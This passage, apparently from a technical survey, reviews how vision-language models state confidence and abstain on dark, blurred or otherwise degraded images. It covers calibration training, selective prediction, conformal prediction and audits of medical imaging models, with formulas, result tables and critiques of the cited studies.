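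$$q=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\,\phi_j\Big),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

The inputs $\phi_j$ are the token probability, the stated confidence, the agreement between them, the gap between the two most probable options, and the negative entropy over all the options. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. No weight can be negative, so raising an input never lowers the result. Dang and colleagues fit the weights on questions with known answers, then shift b until average confidence equals average accuracy.

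The combined score usually improved calibration, sometimes greatly. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-8B had an ECE of 0.42 for stated confidence, 0.51 for token probability and 0.02 for the combined score. But the combined score's AUROC was 0.60, lower than the 0.70 for stated confidence alone. It matched the model's overall accuracy almost perfectly but was worse at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, which is necessary for choosing which answers to pass to a person.

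Dang and colleagues did not test degraded images. Their method may well have trouble with them, because its last step shifts average confidence to match the accuracy measured on the fitting questions. If the images in those questions are sharp and later ones are dark, the shift will leave confidence too high, much as temperature scaling did in Ferdous's food test.

### Training models to state better confidence

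Developers can also reward a model for accurate confidence during training. *VL-Calibration* (2026), by Xiao, Xu and Gan, builds on a reward from earlier research:

$$R = a-(c-a)^2$$

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20%. If the model is right 30% of the time on some kind of question, it loses an average of 0.57 points by stating 90% and 0.21 by stating 30%. Stating 30% gives the smallest average loss, so the reward favours confidence that matches accuracy. A reward for correctness alone would not depend on the stated confidence, so it would not favour one figure over another.

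VL-Calibration separates a model's confidence in what it saw from its confidence in its reasoning. This could help with degraded images, where the problem is usually in what the model sees. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* found that the visual confidence score often barely changed when earlier parts of the response were varied. This happened in about 64–73% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B before VL-Calibration training and 70–79% after it. Training had not tied the score more closely to the model's own description of the image, so a model could describe a label as blurred and still report high visual confidence.

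Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, target image damage directly. During training, the model answers each question eight times with the clean picture and eight times with a damaged copy, and states its confidence each time. One penalty applies when a right answer does not receive clearly higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question. Another applies when confidence does not fall enough on the damaged picture:

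$$\ell = \max\left(0,\; c_{damaged}-c_{clean}+m+\alpha s\right)$$

The severity s runs from 0 to 1, and m and α set the size of the required drop. If m were 0.05 and α were 0.2, damage of severity 0.5 would require confidence to fall by 15 percentage points. A model that stated 90% for both pictures would receive a penalty of 0.15.

They tested the result on six multiple-choice benchmarks with eight kinds of damage. In the table, "severe" averages the three highest severities.

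| Model | Training | Accuracy, clean / severe | ECE, clean / severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Correctness reward only | 63.0% / 61.8% | 0.32 / 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With both penalties | 64.3% / 62.4% | 0.27 / 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Correctness reward only | 52.7% / 50.0% | 0.32 / 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | With both penalties | 59.0% / 56.8% | 0.29 / 0.30 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Correctness reward only | 43.7% / 43.6% | 0.35 / 0.36 |
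| InternVL3.5-8B | With both penalties | 55.2% / 53.3% | 0.30 / 0.32 |

Calibration improved in all three models, but an average error of about 0.3 is still large. Stated confidence also seems to have barely changed with image damage. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average stated confidence was about 91% on clean pictures and 92% on severely damaged ones, compared with about 95% and 96% before the extra training. The penalties seem to have lowered this model's confidence slightly on clean and damaged pictures alike.

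These benchmarks don't show how the trained models would behave when a label has become unreadable. Even severe damage lowered the models' accuracy by less than 3 points, so either the images were still mostly readable or many of the questions could be answered with little help from the picture. A model that ignored the damage would therefore have looked almost as well calibrated as before.

Cui and colleagues trained five versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, each on pictures damaged at one fixed severity. At every test severity, including the highest, the versions trained at 0.6 or above were worse calibrated than those trained at 0.2 or 0.4. Putting too much weight on the damage penalty cut accuracy to 59%.

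### Cost and access

The methods differ widely in what they require from a developer.

| Method | Extra work for each question | Access needed | Tested on degraded images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers | None | Yes, real and simulated |
| VSE | Ten more answers, to noisy copies | None | No |
| VL-Uncertainty | Five more answers in Wang and colleagues' version | None | Yes, real and simulated |
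| VAUQ | A repeat calculation with hidden patches, no new answer | Token probabilities and attention weights | Yes, real and simulated |
| BICR | Almost none | Internal states, plus labelled answers for training | Yes, real and simulated |
| Dang and colleagues' combined score | None | Probabilities of the answer options, plus labelled answers | No |
| Cui and colleagues' training | None once trained | The model's weights | Yes, simulated |

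Park and colleagues found that semantic entropy took 12.4 seconds per question on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 2.2 for VAUQ and 1.8 for stated confidence. A ten-second delay might be acceptable in a radiology department, but it would be too long for a driver-assistance system.

Developers who use a closed commercial model cannot read its attention weights or retrain it, so often they can only repeat the question. Repeating it with noisy copies of the image costs no more than repeating it with the original, and worked better on ambiguous pictures. Any developer with a few hundred labelled photographs could test whether it also works better on dark or blurred ones.

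## Can a model decline when the image is too poor?

A confidence signal protects users only if the system acts on it. In selective prediction, the system answers when its confidence score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, describe such a system by its coverage C and its risk R. For N questions, let $g_i$ be 1 if the system answers question i and 0 if it abstains, and let $a_i$ be the accuracy of its answer. Then

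$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i,\qquad R=\frac{\sum_i (1-a_i)\,g_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if answers with higher scores are more often correct. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold, and a smaller area under it is better.

Ortiz (2026) measured such a curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, and its stated confidence was the score.

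| Threshold | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

Coverage falls in jumps because the model repeatedly output the same few numbers, such as 0.7 and 0.9. A developer could therefore choose a risk of about 9% or about 2%, but little in between. The last row is based on 52 answers, one of which was wrong.

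### A threshold that fails in the dark

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants at most 1% of a label reader's answers to be wrong and sets the confidence threshold for answering using 1,000 sharp photographs. Users then send 1,000 dark ones. The model's confidence hardly changes, but its accuracy falls from 94% to 61%.

| Confidence | Sharp: answers | Sharp: wrong | Dark: answers | Dark: wrong |
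|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 800 | 8 | 720 | 216 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 150 | 30 | 200 | 110 |
| Below 0.7 | 50 | 22 | 80 | 60 |

A threshold of 0.9 gives 80% coverage and 1% risk on the sharp photographs, but 72% coverage and 30% risk on the dark ones. Nobody checks the answers once the reader is in use, so the developer sees the small drop in coverage but not the rise in risk. Even if only one photograph in ten is dark, the overall risk is 3.6%, and three quarters of the errors come from the dark photographs.

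Real thresholds sometimes hold. In Ferdous's food test, one held for the larger model but not for the smaller one. Ortiz's threshold of 0.71 also held when he cut the number of video frames from about 18 to 6. Risk stayed near 9%, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

Ortiz nevertheless counts this as a failure, because the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9 with a third of the frames. That standard seems too strict, since confidence should follow accuracy and losing the frames raised the error rate without a threshold by only 4 points. The token probabilities are more worrying, because when the model was given only the first half of each video, accuracy fell by 5 points but the average probability of its answer fell by only 1. Heavier JPEG compression raised the error rate by just 0.6 points, so none of these conditions tested the threshold on pictures that were close to unreadable.

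### From 7% to 33% of questions

Whitehead and colleagues were the first to study abstention systematically in visual question answering. They tested four models on everyday photographs and measured how many questions each could answer with an error rate of 1% on the questions it answered. Their best model, CLIP-ViL, had an overall accuracy of 70% and could have answered 66% of the questions at that error rate with perfect abstention. When the decision to abstain was based on the probability the model assigned to its answer, it could answer only 6.8%.

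They then trained a small extra network, the Selector, to predict how accurate each answer would be from the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer. It raised coverage at 1% risk to 15.7%. A version that used only the image could not answer any questions even at 10% risk. This makes sense because a blurred photograph may show the colour of a box but not the dose printed on it. The result suggests a limit to checks that reject images before the model receives the question. However, the photographs were ordinary ones, so the image-only version had few differences in quality to learn from.

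Whitehead and colleagues also proposed a single score, Effective Reliability. A correct answer earns up to 1 point, a completely wrong answer loses c points, and an abstention earns 0. With c set to 100, CLIP-ViL scored −21.6 points per question when it answered every question and 0.08 with the Selector. Perfect abstention would have earned 0.70.

A selector has to learn from the model's mistakes, but a model makes unusually few mistakes on its own training questions. Whitehead and colleagues therefore set some questions aside for training the Selector. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, used all the data to train both the model and the selector. They split the data into ten parts and trained ten copies of the model, leaving out a different part each time. Each copy then answered the questions left out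 of its training, and they used the results to train the selector to recognize hard questions.

Their best coverage at 1% risk was 32.92%, compared with 15.79% for the earlier method. But those two figures come from different models.

| Model | Coverage at 1% risk, own probability | Earlier Selector | Learning from Your Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 5.0% | 15.8% | 18.4% |
| OFA-Base | 3.5% | 23.8% | 27.7% |
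| OFA-Large | 20.6% | 30.9% | 32.9% |

For any one model, the new method added 2 to 4 points. Most of the doubling came from replacing CLIP-ViL with OFA-Large.

Dancette and colleagues then mixed in adversarial questions, which people had written to make such models fail. When these made up 10% of the questions, OFA-Large's coverage at 1% risk fell to 25.4% with the new selector. With the model's own probability as the score, coverage fell from 16.3% to 1.3% (for a version trained on more data than the one in the table). These figures assume that someone who knows the answers picks the best threshold for each mixture. In practice a developer sets the threshold beforehand, and Dancette and colleagues found that thresholds chosen on familiar questions did not generalize. When two thirds of the questions were adversarial, most models scored below zero on Effective Reliability with c at 100,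 so they would have scored higher by declining every question. The study did not test image quality, because only the questions changed and the photographs came from the same collection.

Later researchers have mostly used models without retraining them. *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024) selects answers from closed models by how consistent the answers are, and *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) adds a memory of stored examples to an existing model. *SIEVES* (2026) scores the visual evidence for an answer and includes blind users' phone photographs among its five unfamiliar test sets. In medicine, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compared eight uncertainty methods on 12 models and found that their uncertainty signals were weakest where accuracy was lowest.

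### Allowing the answer "unknown"

A developer can also let the model decline to answer instead of using a score. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, the journal version of their 2025 study, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) report that this made models nearly perfectly robust in several tests.

Wang and Nalisnick tested this one-sentence instruction on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with noise, blur, pixelation or an overlaid pattern at increasing strength. With the instruction added, the models rejected more photographs as the damage increased, and their accuracy on the photographs they still labelled became nearly perfect. Llama 3.2, for example, labelled a noisy photograph of a cat "Dog" without the instruction and "unknown" with it.

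The added sentence gives the developer only one point on the risk-coverage curve, with no threshold to adjust if the risk is still too high. Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2 rejected few images and gained almost nothing from the added sentence when they had to output the label alone, but they did much better when they first had to describe the picture. Newer models were less sensitive to the answer format.

The remedy barely helped with the ambiguous galaxies, and some models rejected far too many electrocardiograms (ECGs). The test mixed 1,000 real ECGs with 500 drawings of random lines, and the models had to return "unknown" for anything that was not an ECG or that they could not classify. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 500 drawings, but these made up only 36% of its rejections, so it must also have rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real ECGs. By the same calculation, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected about 760. The smaller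 and older Qwen 2 7B rejected nearly all the drawings and almost none of the real ECGs, so neither size nor age explains the difference.

### Videos whose outcome cannot be known

TRAPSBench, by Pramono and colleagues, pairs answerable and unanswerable physics videos to check whether models answer when they should decline, or the reverse. In some pairs a wall hides the result, and in others the video stops before a tumbling die settles. Other items leave the video intact but ask an impossible question, such as one about a ball of a colour that does not appear. An earlier set, *CertainlyUncertain*, used the same pairing for 178,000 questions about still images. Its creators edited some of the images to remove the evidence.

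The TRAPSBench score multiplies accuracy on the answerable items by the difference between two abstention rates:

$$PECS = Acc\times\max(0,\;Abs_{unanswerable}-Abs_{answerable})$$

A model scores 0 if it always abstains or never abstains. The researchers ran the 16 models with a standard prompt, then with a prompt instructing them to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. The table gives results for five of the models, with the standard-prompt result first in each cell.

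| Model | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% / 78% | 1.5% / 4.3% | 0.29 / 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% / 86% | 1.5% / 4.9% | 0.20 / 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% / 64% | 0.7% / 1.7% | 0.13 / 0.45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% / 34% | 0.1% / 0.9% | 0.02 / 0.22 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% / 76% | 2.8% / 25.6% | 0.16 / 0.22 |

When the commercial models were allowed to decline, they declined many more unanswerable items, with little effect on the items they could answer. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, also began to decline a quarter of the items it could have answered.

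These averages include the impossible questions, which the models detected much more easily than missing visual evidence. In the scenes with unpredictable motion, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 55% of the impossible questions but only 6.5% of the questions about videos that stopped too early. The lower figure is more relevant to a user with a dark photograph, who usually asks a sensible question.

Pramono and colleagues also changed Qwen3-VL-8B's internal states by adding the average difference between its states for unanswerable and answerable videos. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", the model then declined to answer for 54% of answerable videos, up from 11%. With the standard prompt, the share rose only from 0% to 1%. The standard prompt therefore seems to suppress abstention in this model even when the internal signal is strong. LLaVA-Video-7B showed no such suppression.

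Reasoning did not reliably lead models to decline more unanswerable items. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49% of them with reasoning switched on and 34% with it off. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined 29%, compared with 38% for the ordinary version, although about a quarter of the reasoning traces that the researchers examined contained expressions of doubt.

Hao and Floresca point out that, in their own tests on degraded medical images, removing the "I don't know" option also changes the wording and the available answers, which weakens comparisons between prompts.

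### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the hand-tuned threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The system returns a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. If the set contains only one drug name, it can serve as an answer, but a set of eight warns the user that the reading is uncertain.

The developer first collects n labelled images, called the calibration set, and gives each a score that is high when the model did badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability of the right answer. If α is the acceptable rate of misses, the threshold $\hat q$ is the k-th smallest score, where

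$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

For a new image X, the set C(X) contains every answer whose score is no higher than $\hat q$, and the true answer Y satisfies

$$P(Y\in C(X))\ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 calibration images and α at 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.95, the set for a new label contains every drug to which the model gives a probability of at least 5%. The guarantee holds because the new image's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model's probabilities need not be calibrated for the guarantee to hold, but poor ones make the sets larger.

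Statisticians also call this 90% "coverage", but here the word means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of questions the model answers. "Set coverage" is a clearer name.

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new image among the calibration images would make no statistical difference. Dark photographs break this assumption if the calibration images were sharp. The model gives the right answer less probability, so the scores move towards the top of the ranking and the sets miss the right answer more often than the guarantee allows.

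Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured the loss of set coverage on corrupted ImageNet photographs. They tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which match a picture to one of many labels and do not write answers. With a target of 90%, coverage changed as follows from the mildest corruption to the worst.

| Model | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
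|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.5% | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| SigLIP | 88.5% | 70.0% |

An average can also hide much worse failures. On sketches of the same kinds of object, all three models kept an average set coverage of about 86%, but coverage was below 70% for 10–12% of the object types and zero for the worst type.

Several corrections exist. Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration images that resemble the new ones, which requires a good estimate of how the images have changed. Adaptive methods enlarge the sets after a miss and shrink them after a success, so they need to learn the right answers during use. Sharma and Dutta tested some other options on the sketches, with these results for CLIP:

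| Method | What the developer needs | Set coverage | Worst object type | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing more | 86% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Conf-OT, which realigns the scores | A batch of unlabelled new images | 90% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Deferring when a set has more than 5 labels | Nothing more | 88% of the 47% kept | Not comparable | 2.3 |
| New threshold for each object type | Labelled new images of every type | 91% | 75% | 39.2 |

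For a camera that sometimes works in the dark, the easiest option is to defer when the model's prediction set is large. This has no formal guarantee, because the model's own output determines which images it answers. Another option is to calibrate on worse images than the system is likely to encounter. Sharma and Dutta found that with thresholds set on sketches, the prediction sets for ordinary photographs contained the correct answer 93% of the time. They caution that they compared only a few collections and that the result may not hold for every kind of image damage.

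Open-ended answers have no fixed list of options from which to build a set. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) instead splits a reply into separate claims and controls the risk among those the system asserts. It picks the lowest threshold for asserting a claim at which an upper confidence bound on the calibration risk stays within the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1% requires about 300 answers without an error, or about 600 if the developer compares 20 thresholds and corrects for that. In the label-reader example, 8 errors in 800 answers would be compatible with a true risk as high as about 1.8%, so the threshold would fail this test even for sharp photographs. The guarantee again covers only claims exchangeable with the calibration data.

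### The cost of declining too often

A system with a strict risk limit may withhold most of its correct answers. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) set a 10% risk limit for BLIP2, a 2023 model, on questions that require common sense. BLIP2 answered about 4% of the questions and withheld 94% of its correct answers.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a refusal. Effective Reliability treats an abstention as free, but a blind user with no one else to ask pays a price for each one. In Kalai and colleagues' scoring scheme, with a penalty of c points for a wrong answer, adding a cost of b points for an abstention lowers the chance of being right that justifies an answer to

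$$t=\frac{c-b}{1+c}$$

When the penalty c for a wrong answer is 3 points, deducting 1 point for declining lowers the confidence needed to answer from 75% to 50%. The same model reading the same label might therefore reasonably decline to answer a pharmacist, who can pick up the box, but give an answer with a warning to someone alone at home.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to recover the lost answers with ReCoVERR, a method that looks for more evidence before the system abstains. In one example, BLIP2 answered with low confidence that a floor had tiles in two colours. ReCoVERR then used a language model to generate related questions, and BLIP2 answered one with high confidence that the tiles were red and white. Because this supported the first answer, the system gave that answer instead of abstaining.

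| Model and risk limit | Coverage, threshold only | Coverage, ReCoVERR | Risk, threshold only | Risk, ReCoVERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, 10% | 3.8% | 26.0% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 10% | 25.1% | 45.4% | 8.2% | 11.3% |
| BLIP2, 20% | 24.1% | 47.3% | 14.9% | 21.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 20% | 59.3% | 72.7% | 16.5% | 19.5% |

Coverage rose substantially, but three of the four results exceed the risk limit. The comparison also somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because risk under the plain threshold stayed well below the limit and the model could have answered more questions before reaching it.

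ReCoVERR accepts a supporting answer only if the model is confident in it. When Srinivasan and colleagues lowered the required confidence from 80% to 50%, the risk for a calibrated version of BLIP2 rose from 16% to 28%. They tested only ordinary photographs, but the method could fail in the same way on a dark one if the model confidently misreads it, since every supporting answer comes from the same picture. Asking the user for a brighter photograph is likely to add more evidence than asking the model more questions about the dark one.

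## How do medical models behave on degraded images?

Medical scans can be degraded when a patient moves during an MRI, or when a CT scanner is set to a low radiation dose, which makes the picture noisier. Repeating a scan takes time and, with X-rays or CT, exposes the patient to more radiation, so doctors often have to work with the picture they have. In tests on degraded scans, vision-language models lose some accuracy, and their confidence falls less than their accuracy does. Models of the same kind also make many confident errors on undamaged scans, so degradation doesn't explain all of their overconfidence.

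### Forty models on damaged scans

The broadest test is *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, March 2026). It tested 40 models, most released in 2024 and 2025, on 24,894 multiple-choice questions covering seven kinds of image: MRI, CT, X-ray, ultrasound, close-up skin images, tissue slides and endoscopy.

The researchers used software to apply 18 types of damage. Some, such as blur and Gaussian noise, can affect any image, while others imitate faults specific to one kind of machine. A CT scanner measures X-rays from many angles and calculates an image from them, so leaving out some angles produces streaks and shadows. An MRI scan that collects too little data can show ghost copies of the anatomy.

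Three radiologists set the severity levels by viewing each type of damage at a range of strengths and marking two points. Up to the "mild" point, the features needed for a diagnosis stay intact. At the "severe" point, diagnosis is difficult but still possible. The clean original is the third level. The radiologists also removed about 8% of the questions, because the damage had made them unanswerable or because the text alone revealed the answer.

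Every severely degraded image should therefore still allow a correct answer, so a model that declined would be too cautious. The models could not decline, because the prompt told them to reply with a single letter.

| Model | Clean | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 74.0% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.3% |
| Hulu-Med-14B (medical) | 70.0% | 70.2% | 65.4% |
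| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 69.7% | 67.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.0% | 58.9% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.6% | 58.3% | 52.9% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 54.9% | 53.1% | 49.2% |
| Average of all 40 | 61.5% | 60.4% | 55.7% |

Severe image damage lowered each model's accuracy by 3 to 9 percentage points. Liu and colleagues overstate this drop when they call it a "severe accuracy collapse". On severely damaged images, InternVL3-78B still scored higher than 30 of the 40 models did on clean ones.

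They also describe a "cliff effect", because the average loss rises from about 1 point at the mild level to 6 at the severe level. But the levels reflect radiologists' judgements and are not equal steps in physical damage. The loss may grow faster between mild and severe because the damage increases much more there than between the original and mild.

The type of damage also mattered. Averaged over both levels, changes in brightness and contrast lowered scores by 2.0 points, noise and blur by about 3, and artefacts, most of them specific to CT or MRI, by 5.4. Scores fell 4.6 points in a category called "motion interference", but 91% of those images were only rotated. Liu and colleagues suggest that models do poorly on scanner artefacts because the everyday pictures they were trained on contain none. That explanation seems incomplete, since the scores of models with medical training fell just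 as much (5.5 points).

Questions about treatment lost the least accuracy, but the models averaged only 20% on them and so had little to lose.

### Does the "AI Dunning-Kruger effect" exist?

Liu and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were, but measured the agreement among ten replies to each question. If $p_i$ is the share of replies that chose option i out of K options, the confidence is

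$$C = 1-\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

Ten identical replies give a confidence of 1, and replies spread evenly over all the options give 0. The "calibration shift" is the average confidence minus the accuracy, so a positive value counts as overconfidence.

This scale is not a probability. If nine out of ten replies agree, C is 0.77 on a question with four options and 0.53 on one with two. With four options, C never exceeds the share of replies that gave the most common answer, so the formula doesn't exaggerate the overconfidence, at least on those questions.

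The shift was positive for all 40 models, even on clean images, and it grew as the images became more degraded. Liu and colleagues plot the shifts without listing the values, but their accuracy figures suggest how much they grew. If a model's replies agreed as often on severely degraded images as on clean ones, its shift would grow by the accuracy it lost, which is 3 to 9 points.

They name the pattern after the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it. One of the two claims under this label is that a model becomes more overconfident as image damage makes it less accurate. The test for this claim is lenient because it requires only that accuracy falls and overconfidence does not shrink. If a model's confidence fell by 4 points while its accuracy fell by 5, it would count as showing the effect, even though its confidence had clearly dropped.

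The other claim is that weaker models are more overconfident than stronger ones. This follows almost automatically from the formula, which subtracts accuracy from average confidence. If two models both had an average confidence of 0.90, one with 45% accuracy would have a shift of 45 points and one with 70% accuracy would have a shift of 20.

None of the models assessed its own ability. Agreement measures only consistency, and a model can repeat the same misreading ten times. The average shift also doesn't show whether disagreement was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The evidence suggests that image damage makes answers less accurate without making them correspondingly less consistent.

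### Following a case until the model breaks down

An average over all questions combines scans that a model could never interpret with scans that it could interpret until they were degraded. In work from October 2026, Hao and Floresca separated the two by keeping only cases that a model had answered correctly and confidently on the clean image. They then followed each case through 15 severity levels, from clean (level 0) to completely black (level 14), once with noise and once with blur.

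The cases came from retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, pictures of skin lesions, and yes/no questions about radiology images. Each list of answers included "I don't know". An answer counted as confident if its entropy was below 0.30, which means a probability of about 91% or more if the model split its probability between only two options.

The breaking threshold is the first level at which the model does no better than a fixed answer would:

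$$s^*=\min\{\,s : A(s)\le p_{max}\,\}$$

Here A(s) is the share of cases still answered correctly and confidently at level s, and $p_{max}$ is the share of cases in the sample that have the most common correct answer. The retinal sample had 64 cases from each of four grades, so always giving the same grade would be right 25% of the time. The threshold is therefore the level at which A(s) falls to 25% or less.

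The table shows what MedGemma did at the threshold. The levels for noise and blur are not comparable with each other.

| Images | Damage | Threshold | Still answered | Wrong | Wrong and confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Noise | 4 | 65% | 38% | 17% |
| Retina | Blur | 7 | 16% | 9% | 1% |
| Skin | Noise | 3 | 100% | 64% | 9% |
| Skin | Blur | 5 | 100% | 65% | 17% |
| Radiology | Noise | 8 | 84% | 17% | 6% |
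| Radiology | Blur | 7 | 87% | 20% | 9% |

Hao and Floresca call any answer a model still gives at the threshold a "mirage", whether it is right or wrong, so the rates of 16% to 100% are not error rates. On the noisy radiology images, MedGemma still answered 84% of the questions, and most of those answers were correct. The skin results are more worrying because MedGemma almost never declined to answer, and beyond the blur threshold, 78.5% of its wrong answers still passed the original confidence test.

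The lowest rate, 16% for blurred retinal images, is also the least reliable. It rose to 72% when Hao and Floresca calculated $p_{max}$ from all the suitable retinal cases instead of the balanced sample. The rates for skin stayed at 98% or higher.

The order of the options had an even larger effect. With "I don't know" at the end of the list, MedGemma declined to answer for every black image in the retinal set. With that option at the beginning or in the middle, it declined for none of them. Its refusals therefore depended on the layout of the question and did not show that it had recognized a missing image.

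Some apparent robustness came from MedGemma's tendency to answer "No", its most common answer to a black picture. In the noise test, 37 of the 128 radiology answers stayed correct all the way to the black picture, and the right answer was "No" for 34 of them.

Hao and Floresca trained classifiers on MedGemma's internal states to predict whether it would answer or decline at the threshold. The classifiers achieved an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99 for the retinal and radiology images. The researchers could not train one for skin images because the model declined too rarely. The internal states for the clean image also predicted the later choice, but less accurately (0.71 to 0.83).

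A developer could not use such a classifier directly as a safeguard, because it predicts whether the model will decline rather than whether it should. For the retinal photographs, whether the model declined depended on the position of the option, so the classifier may partly have detected the effect of that position.

All of these results describe one model, MedGemma. Hao and Floresca also tried LLaVA-Med, another medical model, and Ovis, a general one, but neither gave enough confident correct answers on clean images for them to measure a drop in performance on degraded ones. LLaVA-Med was unsure about nearly everything. Ovis declined to answer almost all of the retinal and radiology questions and gave the same letter for every skin lesion that they checked.

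### Confident errors on clean scans

On clean images, MedGemma gave a confident wrong answer to 20–25% of the questions in each collection and declined to answer at most 3%. Hao and Floresca discarded these cases.

*Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, August 2026) audited six open models for this kind of error, using 4,032 undamaged brain MRI slices from 250 people. The questions covered the type of scan, the direction of the slice, whether the image showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible, and on which side. The models also gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The last column of the table comes from a separate check with 70 images that were not brain scans, such as ordinary photographs and pure noise.

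| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence when wrong | Wrong with confidence of 80 or more | Declined appropriately, non-brain images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 67% | 97 | 33% | 75% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57% | 95 | 43% | 50% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 57% | 92 | 43% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56% | 82 | 36% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 92 | 46% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51% | 84 | 36% | 37% |

Between a third and nearly half of all answers were confident but wrong, and the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.27 to 0.40. Gemma 4 12B was the most confident model when wrong, and it made the fewest confident errors only because it was the most accurate.

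MedGemma-4B is a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, so comparing the two shows roughly what medical training changed. MedGemma was better than Gemma at detecting tumours but worse at telling brain scans from other images, and its average confidence when wrong was slightly higher.

These error rates can't be compared exactly with those from MedQ-Deg, because the questions differ. Some of the MRI questions were very hard, and no model did much better than chance at naming the side of a tumour from one slice. Still, the rate of confident errors on clean scans was far larger than the 3 to 9 point drop in accuracy that severe damage caused in MedQ-Deg. Researchers who tested only damaged scans could easily blame the damage for errors that the model would have made anyway. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues did not damage their scans, so their audit provides a baseline for confident errors but doesn't show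 how poor image quality affects stated confidence.

### Mammograms replaced by blank pictures

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, November 2026) tested how four open models respond when the image contains no medical information. The models were asked to judge breast density and to assign a BI-RADS category, the standard scale radiologists use to report mammograms. The researchers then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank picture, or removed it. Every list of answers included "None of the above", which was the right choice in those three cases.

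This extends the missing-image experiments by Asadi and colleagues to a task that lets models answer "None of the above". The table shows how often each model did so.

| Model | BI-RADS, real mammogram | BI-RADS, no valid mammogram | Density, real mammogram | Density, no valid mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0% | 21% | 0% | 21% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63% | 92% | 33% | 82% |
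| InternVL3-8B | 14% | 91% | 0% | 75% |

Qwen2-VL rejected invalid images, but it also rejected most of the real mammograms on the BI-RADS questions, so a test that used only invalid images would make it look cautious. InternVL3 was the best at telling real mammograms from invalid images, but it gave the correct BI-RADS category for only about 8% of the real ones. None of the four models exceeded the 59% accuracy on these questions that would come from always giving the most common category.

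MedGemma assigned a category with a confidence of about 95 out of 100 even when there was no valid mammogram. Some of its BI-RADS answers may have been defensible for a blank image, because category 0 means that the assessment is incomplete and the patient needs more imaging. Breast density has no such category, yet MedGemma chose "None of the above" only 13% of the time on that task.

The confidence figures could also be misleading when a model did decline to answer. With no image, InternVL3 usually chose "None of the above", which was correct, but its confidence was close to 0. Software that discarded low-confidence answers would have discarded these correct ones.

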